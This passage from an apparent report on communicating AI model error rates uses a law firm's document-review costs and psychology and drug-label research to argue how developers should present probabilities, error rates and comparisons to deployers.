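| 2 | 50% | 2,000 | 2,400 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 5% | 20,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
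| 100 | 1% | 100,000 | 22,000 | 10,000 |

The signal changes the best choice only for the second deployer. The first should still check nothing and the third should still check everything, as they would if they knew only the overall error rate.

Real thresholds vary widely. Richardson lists estimates of *C*/*L* from studies of weather-dependent decisions, including 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for protecting orchards and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of about 64% for content moderation, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost through mistakes.

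When a review costs 64% as much as an error, it is worth paying for only if the model is much more likely to be wrong than right, and few signals can pick out such cases. Bachar and colleagues trained a small model to predict when a language model had misjudged a post, and sent the doubtful posts to reviewers. For GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, they report that this cut costs from $127 to $38 on a test with 150 errors. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, first by leaving out the error's cost and then by subtracting that cost. Their figures imply that the 148 reviews caught about 100 errors and cost as much as 95, so the real saving was only a few dollars. Choosing posts by the probabilities the model assigned to its own answers took 339 reviews, which cost more than all 150 errors combined.

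A developer that labels some outputs "high confidence" has to choose a cutoff without knowing which one each deployer would want. Suppose it labels the 8,000 safer documents, but its own data show that 6,000 of them have a 1% chance of error and 2,000 have a 7% chance, for an average of 2.5%. Given the separate figures, the firm with a loss of 20 per error would check the 7% group too, which would cut its expected cost from 6,000 to 5,200. A firm with a loss of 50 per error should check everything if it has only the label, at a cost of 10,000, but the separate figures would let it leave the 1% group unchecked and lower its expected cost to 7,000.

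The Brier score would barely reflect the difference, improving only from 0.0675 to 0.0670. Developers should therefore publish the probabilities themselves, along with how many test outputs received each one and how many of those were wrong. Each deployer could then repeat this arithmetic with its own costs. It would also help to publish a Brier curve, a plot that *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes. It shows the loss at every ratio of costs, so a deployer can look up the loss at its own ratio, and the area under the curve is the Brier score.

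A deployer may need a different threshold for checking each label. If missing a relevant document costs a firm 100 times as much as a check, and a false alarm costs 4 times as much, the firm should check a "not relevant" label when its chance of error exceeds 1%, and a "relevant" label only when its chance of error exceeds 25%.

### Imperfect checking and limited staff

So far, checking has caught every error. Human reviewers miss some errors and also overturn correct labels, as the contract lawyers did in the document review that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed. Suppose checkers correct a share *s* of the wrong labels and spoil a share *f* of the right ones, and that a spoilt label costs as much as any other error. Checking is then worthwhile when

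*p* > (*C*/*L* + *f*) / (*s* + *f*)

This is a case of Richardson's more general rule, which allows for protection that only partly works. If the firm's lawyers correct 80% of wrong labels and spoil 5% of right ones, the threshold for checking rises from 5% to about 12%. Checking everything now costs 23,000 and checking nothing costs 20,000, because the lawyers spoil 450 good labels when they check everything. Checking only the doubtful 2,000 costs 10,400. The signal therefore saves 9,600 compared with checking nothing, the better of the two blanket policies, instead of 4,000, partly because it keeps the lawyers away from labels that are probably right.

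The same problem arises when another AI system does the checking. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that check citations and found that language models are worth using as checkers only where bad citations are common or where a person filters out the false alarms afterwards. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) studied AI systems that help people audit other models' answers. It found that a checker's high accuracy does not guarantee more efficient auditing, which also depends on how well the checker separates right answers from wrong ones and on the cost of running it.

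Many firms could not check 2,000 documents even if doing so would save money. If the firm has time for only 1,000, it should start with the labels most likely to be wrong. Checking 1,000 documents chosen at random would catch 100 errors and bring the total cost to 19,000, while checking 1,000 from the doubtful group would catch about 400 and bring it to 13,000.

The misstated signal would also help this understaffed firm. The doubtful group actually has a 26% error rate, so 1,000 checks there would catch about 260 errors and bring the total to 15,800. Flores and colleagues point out that only the ranking matters when someone can act on a fixed number of cases. A badly calibrated signal that ranks outputs well is therefore useful to a deployer that checks a fixed number, but dangerous if the deployer uses the stated probabilities to decide how many to check.

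### Errors that come together

Calibration can also hide a pattern in a model's errors. Dey and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but whose wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. The model is perfectly calibrated, and no other label for the 80% would expose the problem, but anyone who looked at the wrong answers could spot it quickly.

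When errors cluster in a few lawsuits, the firm's average bill stays the same if each error costs the same, but the bill becomes much less predictable. Suppose the 2.5% error rate on the 8,000 safer documents is an average over many lawsuits. Nine out of ten lawsuits have no errors in this group, and in the tenth the model handles a type of contract incorrectly and gets a quarter of the documents wrong. In that lawsuit, the firm would miss 2,000 errors and lose 40,000.

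The firm can protect itself by reading a random sample of 20 supposedly safe documents in every lawsuit. If a quarter of the supposedly safe documents in a lawsuit are wrong, the sample will almost certainly include at least one error, and the firm can then check the whole group. This lowers its average bill from 6,000 to about 2,800. A sample of 20 would have been of little use if the errors had been spread evenly across lawsuits. Developers can help deployers decide how to sample by publishing which kinds of errors tend to occur together.

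A firm may also fear one very large loss more than many small ones that add up to the same amount. Richardson shows that such a firm should act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*. A small law firm that could not survive a loss of 40,000 might reasonably check all 10,000 documents.

### When the loss is uncertain

Few firms can put an exact price on a missed document, but with the accurate signal they often don't need to. Checking only the 2,000 doubtful documents is cheapest whenever a missed document costs between 2.5 and 40 times as much as a check, so the firm only needs to know that the cost is in that range.

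A deployer can tie the choice between two models more closely to the loss. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the avoidable loss over only the thresholds a user considers plausible, instead of all those from 0 to 1. They tried this on models that predict breast cancer, which can help doctors decide whether to offer a preventive drug. Recommended thresholds for the drug range from a 1.66% to a 3% risk of cancer. A model tuned for a threshold of 2% had a much worse Brier score than its rivals (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its average avoidable loss within the recommended range was about 18% lower.

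Researchers seldom evaluate models this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At the two conferences that did not specialise in health, accuracy was the most common measure for models that sort cases into two classes. Accuracy treats checking a correct output and missing a wrong one as equally bad. That suits a deployer only if a missed error costs twice as much as a check, since missing the error also saves the cost of checking it. In the cost-loss model, this gives a threshold of 50%, ten times the law firm's.

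## Experiments on stating probabilities in numbers and words

The calculations so far assumed that people at the firm understand a probability and act on it correctly. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, mostly by studying how people interpret medical tests, climate reports and weather forecasts. Most readers can understand a single percentage, but they do much worse when they have to combine several or guess what a writer meant by "likely".

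### What a flag means when the target is rare

Suppose the law firm also wants to find privileged documents, the confidential exchanges between lawyer and client that it may withhold from the other side. A developer offers a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, so the detector flags 90% of the privileged documents. Specificity is the share of the other documents that it leaves unflagged. If 2% of the firm's 10,000 documents are privileged, how likely is it that a flagged document is privileged?

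It is tempting to answer 90%, but counting the documents gives a very different result. The detector flags 180 of the 200 privileged documents. It also flags 10% of the other 9,800, which is 980. That makes 1,160 flags, of which 180 are right, or about 16%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

share of flags that are right = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.155

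The detector sorts 9,000 of the 10,000 documents correctly, so its overall error rate is 10%. But 84% of its flags are wrong, while only 0.2% of the documents it leaves unflagged (20 of 8,840) are misclassified. A lawyer who knew only the overall rate would trust the flags far too much and the unflagged documents too little.

### Natural frequencies

Psychologists call a figure like "180 of 1,160" a natural frequency. It comes from counting cases in a single group, so it reflects how common the target is in that group. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 Austrian students 15 problems, some stated in probabilities and some in natural frequencies. Students got 16% of answers right when given the three usual probabilities (how common the target is, the hit rate and the false alarm rate) and 46% when given the same information as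 natural frequencies. An answer counted as right only if it was exact and the student showed valid working.

*Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999) describes a study in which 48 physicians, with an average of 14 years in practice, estimated how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. Of those who saw probabilities, 8% came close to the correct answer of about 7.5%, compared with 46% of those who saw natural frequencies. Each group had 24 doctors, so about two came close in the first group and eleven in the second.

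Replacing percentages with counts doesn't produce this benefit by itself. A developer could write that its detector "flags 90 of every 100 privileged documents and 10 of every 100 others". These counts come from two separate groups of 100, so the reader can't tell from them that only 2% of documents are privileged, and still has to multiply by that rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage report that people did about as badly with figures in this style as with probabilities.

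Later studies found lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 effects from 30 papers. They confirmed that natural frequencies helped, though less when both formats came with a diagram. In the published version of their analysis, people solved 4% of problems stated in probabilities and 24% of those stated in natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found one reason the second figure was not higher. Many of their participants converted the counts back into probabilities, the method they had learned at school, and then made mistakes in the harder calculation.

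*Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015), the largest trial with doctors, asked 874 of them, mostly in the UK, to estimate the probability that a patient had an invented disease after a positive test. The probability before the test was 50%, and the correct answer was 86%. Only 11.8% of doctors got it right from a short text giving the test's sensitivity and specificity. Adding a tree diagram with natural frequencies raised this to 35.3%. With the tree, 84% correctly reported that 300 of the patients who tested positive had the disease, but most of these doctors failed to convert 300 out of 350 into a percentage. Stating the percentage alongside the counts may therefore be a simple remedy.

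A developer should therefore do the final calculation for its readers and state the result, for example "of 1,160 flagged documents, 180 (16%) are privileged". Participants were not given this number because the experiments tested whether they could work it out, but a developer has no reason to omit it.

In the trial, about 64% of the doctors who saw the tree said they would treat the patient, compared with 56% of those who saw only the text, though a difference this size could be due to chance. The scenario had no correct choice of treatment, so the trial can't show whether better understanding led to better decisions.

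### When the deployer's base rate is different

The count of 180 in 1,160 holds only if 2% of the documents are privileged. This share, called the base rate, differs between deployers. The table shows how the same detector would perform on 10,000 documents at four base rates.

| Share privileged | Documents flagged | Flags that are right | Privileged documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,040 | 45 (4%) | 5 |
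| 2% | 1,160 | 180 (16%) | 20 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 900 (50%) | 100 |
| 30% | 3,400 | 2,700 (79%) | 300 |

In 1999 the psychologists Lewis and Keren argued for publishing sensitivity and specificity, because readers can apply both to a new population once they know its base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that the two rates often change along with the base rate. Mammograms, for example, miss more cancers in younger women, who are also less likely to have cancer. This is a fair warning against applying the rates mechanically. But Lewis and Keren's argument is stronger for a developer than for a doctor, who can look up the base rate for women of a patient's age. A developer may supply thousands of organisations whose base rates it will never learn.

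Developers can publish both by giving the sensitivity and specificity alongside either a table like the one above or a curve that shows the share of flags that are correct at every base rate. When Ben-Shlomo and colleagues tested such a curve, 39.9% of doctors found the right probability with it, slightly more than with the tree. The same curve would have worked for any other patient. With an online calculator, readers wouldn't have to read a graph, but the trial didn't include one.

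Natural frequencies also work badly when one test follows another. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared them with odds, such as "10 to 990", which the reader multiplies by a number for each positive test. Among 329 students, natural frequencies led to more correct answers than odds for a single test (36.2% against 21.6%), but fewer for two positive tests in a row (4.9% against 10.6%).

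Deployers face the same calculation when they run a second detector over the documents flagged by the first. If the second were equally accurate and made its errors independently, it would also flag 162 of the 180 privileged documents and 98 of the 980 others. About 62% of the documents flagged twice would then be privileged. Hardly anyone in the trial could work this out in either format. Independence is also doubtful for AI models, which often repeat their errors. A developer that recommends running two detectors in sequence should test the combination and publish the result.

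### Reading a plain percentage

Many of a developer's figures require no such calculation. "The model mislabels 5% of routine documents" already gives readers the number they need, and writing "5 in 100" instead of "5%" seems to make little difference.

*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues, 2020) compared percentages with counts in a trial of 245 students and patients in Croatia. Participants read summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence and summarises it for the public. The summaries said that a treatment worked for "40%" of people or for "4 out of 10", and participants then answered questions that used the other format. The trial found no difference in comprehension. On its own, this is weak evidence that the formats are equally good, because the main result was only about 1.6 times as likely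 if there was no difference as if there was one. But *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* (Aubertin, Frese and colleagues, 2023), a pilot trial with 227 people in Germany, also found that participants knew nearly the same amount whether they saw counts, percentages or bar charts.

Buljan and colleagues set a different task from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's. Readers of a Cochrane summary had to recognise a single proportion, while the students and doctors in the earlier experiments had to combine three. The results can look contradictory because Buljan and colleagues call "4 out of 10" a natural frequency.

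Developers also choose whether to report errors or successes. In a separate trial with 91 medical students, Buljan and colleagues described treatments either as effective for some share of people or as ineffective for the rest. The wording made no clear difference to how effective the treatments seemed or how willing the students were to use them. The sample was small, but there is no sign here that writing "95% correct" instead of "5% wrong" would mislead readers.

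### "Likely" and other words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, "likely" for one above 66%, and "unlikely" for one below 33%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people in Illinois to read sentences from an IPCC report and give the range of probabilities they thought its writers intended. Among people who didn't see the definitions, only 3% gave a range for "very likely" entirely above 90%, and about a third gave one entirely below 90%. Among people who could open the table of definitions at any time, only 6% gave a range entirely above 90%.

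This is a demanding standard, since someone who answered "85% to 95%" would fail it. But the readers' best guesses also varied widely, and most people put some of the terms in the wrong order at least once. Readers usually erred towards the middle of the scale, taking high probabilities to be lower than the writers meant and low ones to be higher. Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 samples in 24 countries (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70%.

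A deployer might check an output that is 70% likely to be correct but not one that is 90% likely to be. If a model uses "very likely" for a 95% probability that a label is correct, a reader who takes the phrase to mean 70% will think the label is six times as likely to be wrong as it is. That reader would check thousands of documents unnecessarily.

Interpretations of probability words also vary more between readers than within one reader. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that one person may consistently take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%. The same person's interpretation can still change with context, such as how common the event seems.

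Official scales also define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several of them. "Likely" means 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% for NATO. US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%, whereas the IPCC uses it for anything under 10%. Even if two developers each define their terms carefully, a customer who uses both their models could face two meanings for the same word.

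Readers understand probability words much better when the intended numbers appear beside them in the text. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and measured how far each reader's interpretation of the probability range overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Linking to a table of definitions, or showing the range when the reader hovered over the word, did not substantially increase the overlap. Few people seem to use such aids. In an earlier online study they cite, participants opened the linked table about one time in eight.

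A definition in a model card is further from the model's output than a linked table, so it is unlikely to help someone reading that output. If a model states its confidence in words, the developer should have it give the number too, every time. Developers should also give numbers with words such as "rare" or "occasional" in a list of known errors.

Writers who can't justify a single number can give a range, such as "likely (60–80%)". The range shows that the estimate is imprecise, but readers still know that the writer doesn't mean 95%. This resolves most of the objection, often made by people who prefer words, that numbers convey a precision the writer doesn't have.

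### Rain forecasts and icy roads

Numbers can also be ambiguous if readers don't know what they count. In *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of ten days with such a forecast. New York was the only city where a majority chose this answer. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day. The second most common was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

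A model's "90% confidence" in a ten-page contract summary could cause the same confusion. It might mean that 90% of such summaries contain no errors, or that 90% of the statements in this one are correct. These can be very different, as with the error rates per claim and per reply that OpenAI measured for GPT-5. The developer can remove the ambiguity by stating what it counted, as in "of 1,000 test summaries given this score, 900 contained no error".

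People who misread a forecast may still use it well. Joslyn and LeClerc tested this in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), with a task very close to the cost-loss model. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. For each simulated night, they could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Everyone saw a forecast of the lowest temperature, and some also saw the probability of freezing.

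Those who saw the probability made better decisions, salting more often when it was worth the money and less often when it wasn't, and they trusted the forecast more. When Joslyn and LeClerc made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act on them, while people who saw probabilities were less affected. That makes sense, because a night that stays above freezing contradicts a forecast of −1°C but not a 60% chance of frost.

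Other participants received advice on whether to salt. Advice alone did not improve their decisions, but advice together with the probability gave the best results. A deployer's review software could likewise display both "check this document" and "30% chance of error". The experiment is encouraging because it measured decisions as well as understanding. However, the participants knew exactly what salt and penalties cost and saw trustworthy probabilities, whereas a firm often has only a rough idea of its costs, and its model's confidence may be badly calibrated.

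### Ranges, caveats and trust

A developer may worry that publishing a confidence interval with its error rate will make customers doubt the figure altogether.

The best evidence on this comes from five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website, reported in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, presented alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty in both forms. Their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words.

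A developer therefore loses little trust by printing "5% (3.1% to 6.9%)", and probably less than by writing "actual error rates may vary". The range is also much more useful for planning. Trust isn't the right goal anyway, because customers ought to trust a result less if the developer tested only 50 documents, and a wide interval gives them a reason to.

Those experiments covered public statistics, and the readers had no decision to make. A company comparing two suppliers might react differently. If only one supplier publishes an interval, a buyer could wrongly conclude that its product is worse. No experiment described here tests this, but the risk is a good argument for a common reporting standard.

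The format can change how good a product seems even when the facts are the same. In the trial by Schulz and colleagues, students rated the same medical test as more accurate when told that a positive result raised the odds of infection eightfold than when shown the counts. A developer free to choose the format could pick the one that makes its product look better.

### Numeracy and professional readers

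Numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, affects who benefits from natural frequencies. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found among 342 college students that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were already good with numbers. People with enough mathematical training may not need them. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite their own unpublished work in which such experts reached high accuracy with probabilities. A deployer's data scientists may have this training, but its lawyers, nurses or recruiters probably don't.

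Professional training and experience do not ensure that people calculate probabilities correctly or interpret probability words consistently. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies of people who use test results in their work. In the 13 studies that reported how many could work out the probability of disease from the standard figures, the share ranged from 0% to 61%. Most of those who erred after a positive result overestimated the probability. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which weather forecasters varied as much as anyone else in the numbers they attached to a term when the context changed.

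Training in the calculation itself works much better. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023) spent one hour teaching 577 medical students to turn probabilities into natural frequencies. The share who solved a problem stated in probabilities rose from 36% to 64%, and the share who solved another stated in natural frequencies rose from 68% to 89%. The students answered the same questions before and after, and the study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain may come from practice. Gigerenzer's *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports a larger improvement among 160 gynaecologists, from 21% to 87%. An hour of training takes little time for a firm about to rely on a detector for months, although neither result shows how long the skill lasts.

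The readers most like a deployer's purchasing staff were the healthcare decision-makers in a small interview study, Zhelev, Garside and Hyde's *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers* (2013). They read a review of a diagnostic test aloud and commented on it. One was confused by a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 81%, and admitted to always muddling the two terms. The same person then read a sentence giving the results for 100 patients, and immediately understood that one cutoff would miss two patients and lead to 17 unnecessary treatments, while another would miss three and lead to five. Readers who already understood the technical terms also found the counts useful.

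That sentence also made the decision-makers' choice clear by showing how many missed cases and false alarms each cutoff would produce. A developer can write a similar sentence for each setting of its detector, using 10,000 documents and a base rate that the customer supplies.

Developers shouldn't rely on customers to report that they are confused. In one study reviewed by Whiting and colleagues, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive results that are right, but only one could define any of these terms when interviewed. To test its documentation, a developer could give a few customers the detector's figures and ask how many of 1,160 flags they expect to be right.

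## Drug labels: trials of formats and records of prescribing

Drug companies have described the benefits and harms of their products on official labels for decades. In the United States, the company writes the label, mainly for doctors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve it before the drug goes on sale. European regulators work in a similar way, and patients there also get a leaflet in the package. Researchers have tested different ways of presenting this information. They can also look up what doctors prescribed after a warning, so the evidence covers what professionals do as well as what readers understand.

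### The Drug Facts Box

A drug label can run to many pages without stating how well the drug works. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, give the example of Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors also prescribe alongside an antidepressant that hasn't helped enough on its own. The label described Abilify as "superior to placebo" on a depression scale but gave no figure. In the trials behind the approval, patients taking Abilify improved by an average of only three points more on a 60-point scale than patients taking a placebo. An additional 21% of the Abilify patients developed akathisia, a severe restlessness.

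Schwartz and Woloshin's alternative is a one-page table covering one use of one drug. It has a row for each benefit and side effect, one column for people who took the drug and another for people who didn't.

With H. Gilbert Welch, they tested the box in two randomised trials published in 2009. In the first, 109 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with a box for each, and 122 people saw the advertisements with the usual small print. One drug was clearly better, and 68% of the people with boxes chose it, compared with 31% of the others. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70% of the first group and 8% of the second recognised that it was "a lot more effective". In the second trial, 72% of people with boxes correctly identified how much a drug reduced the risk of a heart attack. Of those with small print, 9% did, and 65% overestimated the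 benefit at least tenfold.

These effects are very large, but the people given small print had no figures on benefit. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, object that most earlier studies of such boxes changed the content along with the format, so nobody could tell which had helped. In their own trial, 2,305 UK adults read about antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccination for older people. Half saw the figures in a table and half saw the same figures in sentences. People with the table answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, against 69.7% for people with the text. Six weeks later, when both groups answered from memory, the gap was only two percentage points. The table made no difference to how many people would recommend the treatment to a relative.

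The trials addressed different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable, but adding a missing figure seems to help readers much more than moving a figure from the text into a table. A developer that already publishes its error rates in a paragraph could make them somewhat clearer with a table, but one that publishes only a warning about mistakes could help deployers far more by adding the rates.

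In Brick and colleagues' trial, 120 of the 1,519 people who left comments wanted a larger sample, and many of them seemed to think that "out of 100" meant researchers had studied only 100 people. A developer that writes "5 in 100" could give the same impression, and can avoid it by writing "5% of 2,000 test documents". In an earlier trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with counts, and sometimes better, so they dropped the counts from their box.

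In 2010, the US Congress asked the FDA whether to require standard numerical summaries in drug advertising. The FDA's *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* describes the studies the agency ran in response. In one, about 4,800 people with high cholesterol saw an advertisement for an invented drug. Of those who saw a print version that gave the drug's benefit as both a count and a percentage, 42% could later report how many patients in 100 it would help, compared with 3% of those who saw no figures. The figures did not change people's overall attitude to the drug or their intention to take it.

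Even so, people who saw figures for a highly effective drug had a higher opinion of it than people who saw figures for a weak one, and were more interested in following it up. Useful figures should work this way, making people rely more on a good product and less on a poor one. A study that measures only whether disclosure raises or lowers average reliance could miss this effect entirely.

People also thought the effective drug was less risky, although both versions had identical risks. Similarly, a buyer impressed by a model's accuracy might assume that it keeps client information confidential. Developers should report results for each risk separately, and deployers shouldn't infer one result from another.

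The FDA decided not to require the summaries. Medical officers who tried drafting boxes had found it hard to fit drugs with several uses, or with many different trials, into a standard format. A language model is an extreme case of this problem because customers use it for thousands of tasks. But the FDA was considering a single format for advertisements covering all of a drug's uses, whereas Schwartz and Woloshin's box covers one use at a time. A developer could likewise publish one table for sorting documents and another for summarising them. It could leave cells visibly empty for tasks it hasn't tested, as *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) suggests for gaps in the evidence on drugs.

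### "Common", "uncommon" and "rare"

European guidelines from 1998 gave drug companies a set of words for the frequency of side effects. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials in which people read a leaflet with either these words or numbers, then estimated how likely the side effects were. The last column shows how much higher the average estimate was among people who saw the word.

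| Term | Official meaning | Extra risk people perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 35 percentage points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 11 percentage points |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 percentage points |

If a model invents a citation in 0.5% of legal memos, a developer following the European scale would call this "uncommon". Buyers who read the word as these participants did would expect more than 1,100 faulty memos in 10,000 instead of 50. A developer who chose the word to reassure buyers would therefore worry them more. In the trials, people who saw numbers said they were more likely to take the drug.

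Two British research groups ran all ten trials, and nearly all the participants were imagining that they had to take a drug. Business buyers may read the words differently. But the participants overestimated low probabilities stated in words, as readers did in the IPCC experiments.

Numbers didn't prevent all the errors either. In the trials that reported this, only 9% to 50% of people who had just read a number gave the correct probability. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some may have thought their own risk was above average. A law firm could similarly adjust an error rate for its own documents, and it would have better reason to do so.

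In one trial, Büchter and colleagues compared numbers alone with numbers accompanied by a word. Adding the word seemed to weaken the effect of the number, so that people thought the side effect more likely and gave it more weight in their decision. This is a single trial, and the researchers made the comparison only after seeing the data. The result is compatible with Wintle and colleagues' finding that readers did better with a word and a number than with a word alone. A developer that has a number can probably leave the word out.

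### The missing comparison

An accurate number can still mislead if readers don't know what would have happened without the drug. Mühlbauer, Prinz and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, tested this with 397 people in Germany. They invented a drug but used real data on beta-blockers, a type of heart medicine. Raised blood sugar occurred in 16 in 100 people taking the drug and 13 in 100 people not taking it, so the drug caused about three cases in 100.

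The standard leaflet listed raised blood sugar as a "very common" side effect, affecting more than one patient in ten. Only 2.8% of its readers correctly answered that the drug caused three extra cases per 100 patients, and 84% gave a higher number. Other participants saw the rates with and without the drug and a sentence stating the difference, and 55% to 82% of them answered correctly, depending on the layout.

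Readers of the standard leaflet could not have worked out the right answer, so their low score was partly inevitable. More importantly, they didn't seem to notice that information was missing. Most gave too high a figure, as if the drug had caused most or all of the cases. In an earlier survey by the same research group, more than 80% of health professionals made the same mistake.

An AI error rate published without a comparison leaves the same gap. A law firm that learns that a model mislabels 10% of documents may compare that rate with zero errors instead of with its contract lawyers' error rate. If those lawyers mislabel 8% of similar documents, switching to the model would add 200 errors in 10,000 documents, but if they mislabel 14%, it would prevent 400.

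The developer doesn't know how often the firm's lawyers make mistakes, and the firm may not know either. The firm could find out by having an expert check a random sample of the lawyers' past work. Meanwhile, the developer could give trained people the same test as the model and publish both results. The comparison has to cover the whole process on both sides, including any human filtering of the results, which the first recall figures from the Redgrave review did not do.

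Printing two rates side by side may not be enough. When Mühlbauer and colleagues gave health professionals the rates for people on a placebo without further explanation, the professionals' answers improved only slightly. The sentence stating the difference was probably important, so a developer should include one, such as "4 fewer errors per 100 documents than trained reviewers". Readers may still find this hard to take in. Depression occurred in 9 of 100 people with the invented drug and 12 of 100 without it, yet fewer than half the participants in any group recognised that the drug caused no cases. Mühlbauer and colleagues think the term "side effect" led people to expect harm. The term "error rate" could similarly lead readers to expect harm from a model that makes fewer errors than the people it replaces.

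Advertisers often make the reverse mistake of giving a comparison without the rates behind it. Schwartz and Woloshin cite a claim that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". The drug lowered the risk over four years from 2.8% to 1.5%, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. In Britain in 1995, news reports and letters to doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. Büchter and colleagues note that the risk rose by 0.014 percentage points, but many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions.

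A developer that advertises "half as many errors as our previous model" tells a deployer very little. If the error rate fell from 20% to 10%, the deployer still has 1,000 wrong labels in every 10,000. If it fell from 0.2% to 0.1%, the upgrade prevents ten errors in every 10,000 labels.

### What doctors did after warnings

Participants in these trials answered questionnaires, usually about imaginary treatments, whereas prescription records show what doctors prescribed to real patients. Researchers usually analyse these records as an interrupted time series, estimating the trend before a warning and then measuring whether prescribing jumped or changed direction afterwards. Something else that happened at the same time may have caused the change.

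The FDA's strongest warning is the boxed warning, which it has used since 1979. In March 2020 it announced one for montelukast, an asthma drug, because of reports of depression and suicidal thoughts. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) followed roughly 600,000 to 750,000 insured US patients with asthma each month. The rate at which patients started the drug fell immediately by nearly 30% and stayed down. The share already taking it did not fall immediately and was only about 5% lower by the end of 2022.

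The pandemic began in the same month, but it probably doesn't explain the results, because use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs continued to rise. Patients who were doing well on montelukast may have had good reasons to continue. Some doctors may also have missed the warning. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* cites earlier research that found the same pattern with other drugs, where public health advisories affected new users but not existing ones.

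Some boxed warnings had no measurable effect. Shanmugam and colleagues list those for bupropion, an antidepressant, and for the painkiller tramadol when used around surgery. For one group of antibiotics, prescriptions fell after a warning about nerve damage but not after a later warning about tears in the aorta. A developer therefore can't assume that an official-looking notice will change what its customers do. Existing customers may need particular attention, because they have already built the model into their work and may have seen no problems.

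### Telling readers what to do

Two British warnings about the same danger show how wording and delivery might matter. Doctors often give antipsychotics to people with dementia to calm agitation, although the drugs increase the risk of stroke and death. In *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, Guthrie, Clark and colleagues (2013) studied prescribing at 87 Scottish medical practices after the UK regulator warned about the drugs in 2004 and 2009.

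In 2004 the regulator sent all prescribers an urgent letter telling them not to use two drugs, risperidone and olanzapine, for behavioural symptoms of dementia, and to review every dementia patient already taking a drug of this type. The share of dementia patients on any antipsychotic had been rising. Immediately after the letter it fell by 5.9 percentage points, a drop of more than a quarter, and then stayed almost flat.

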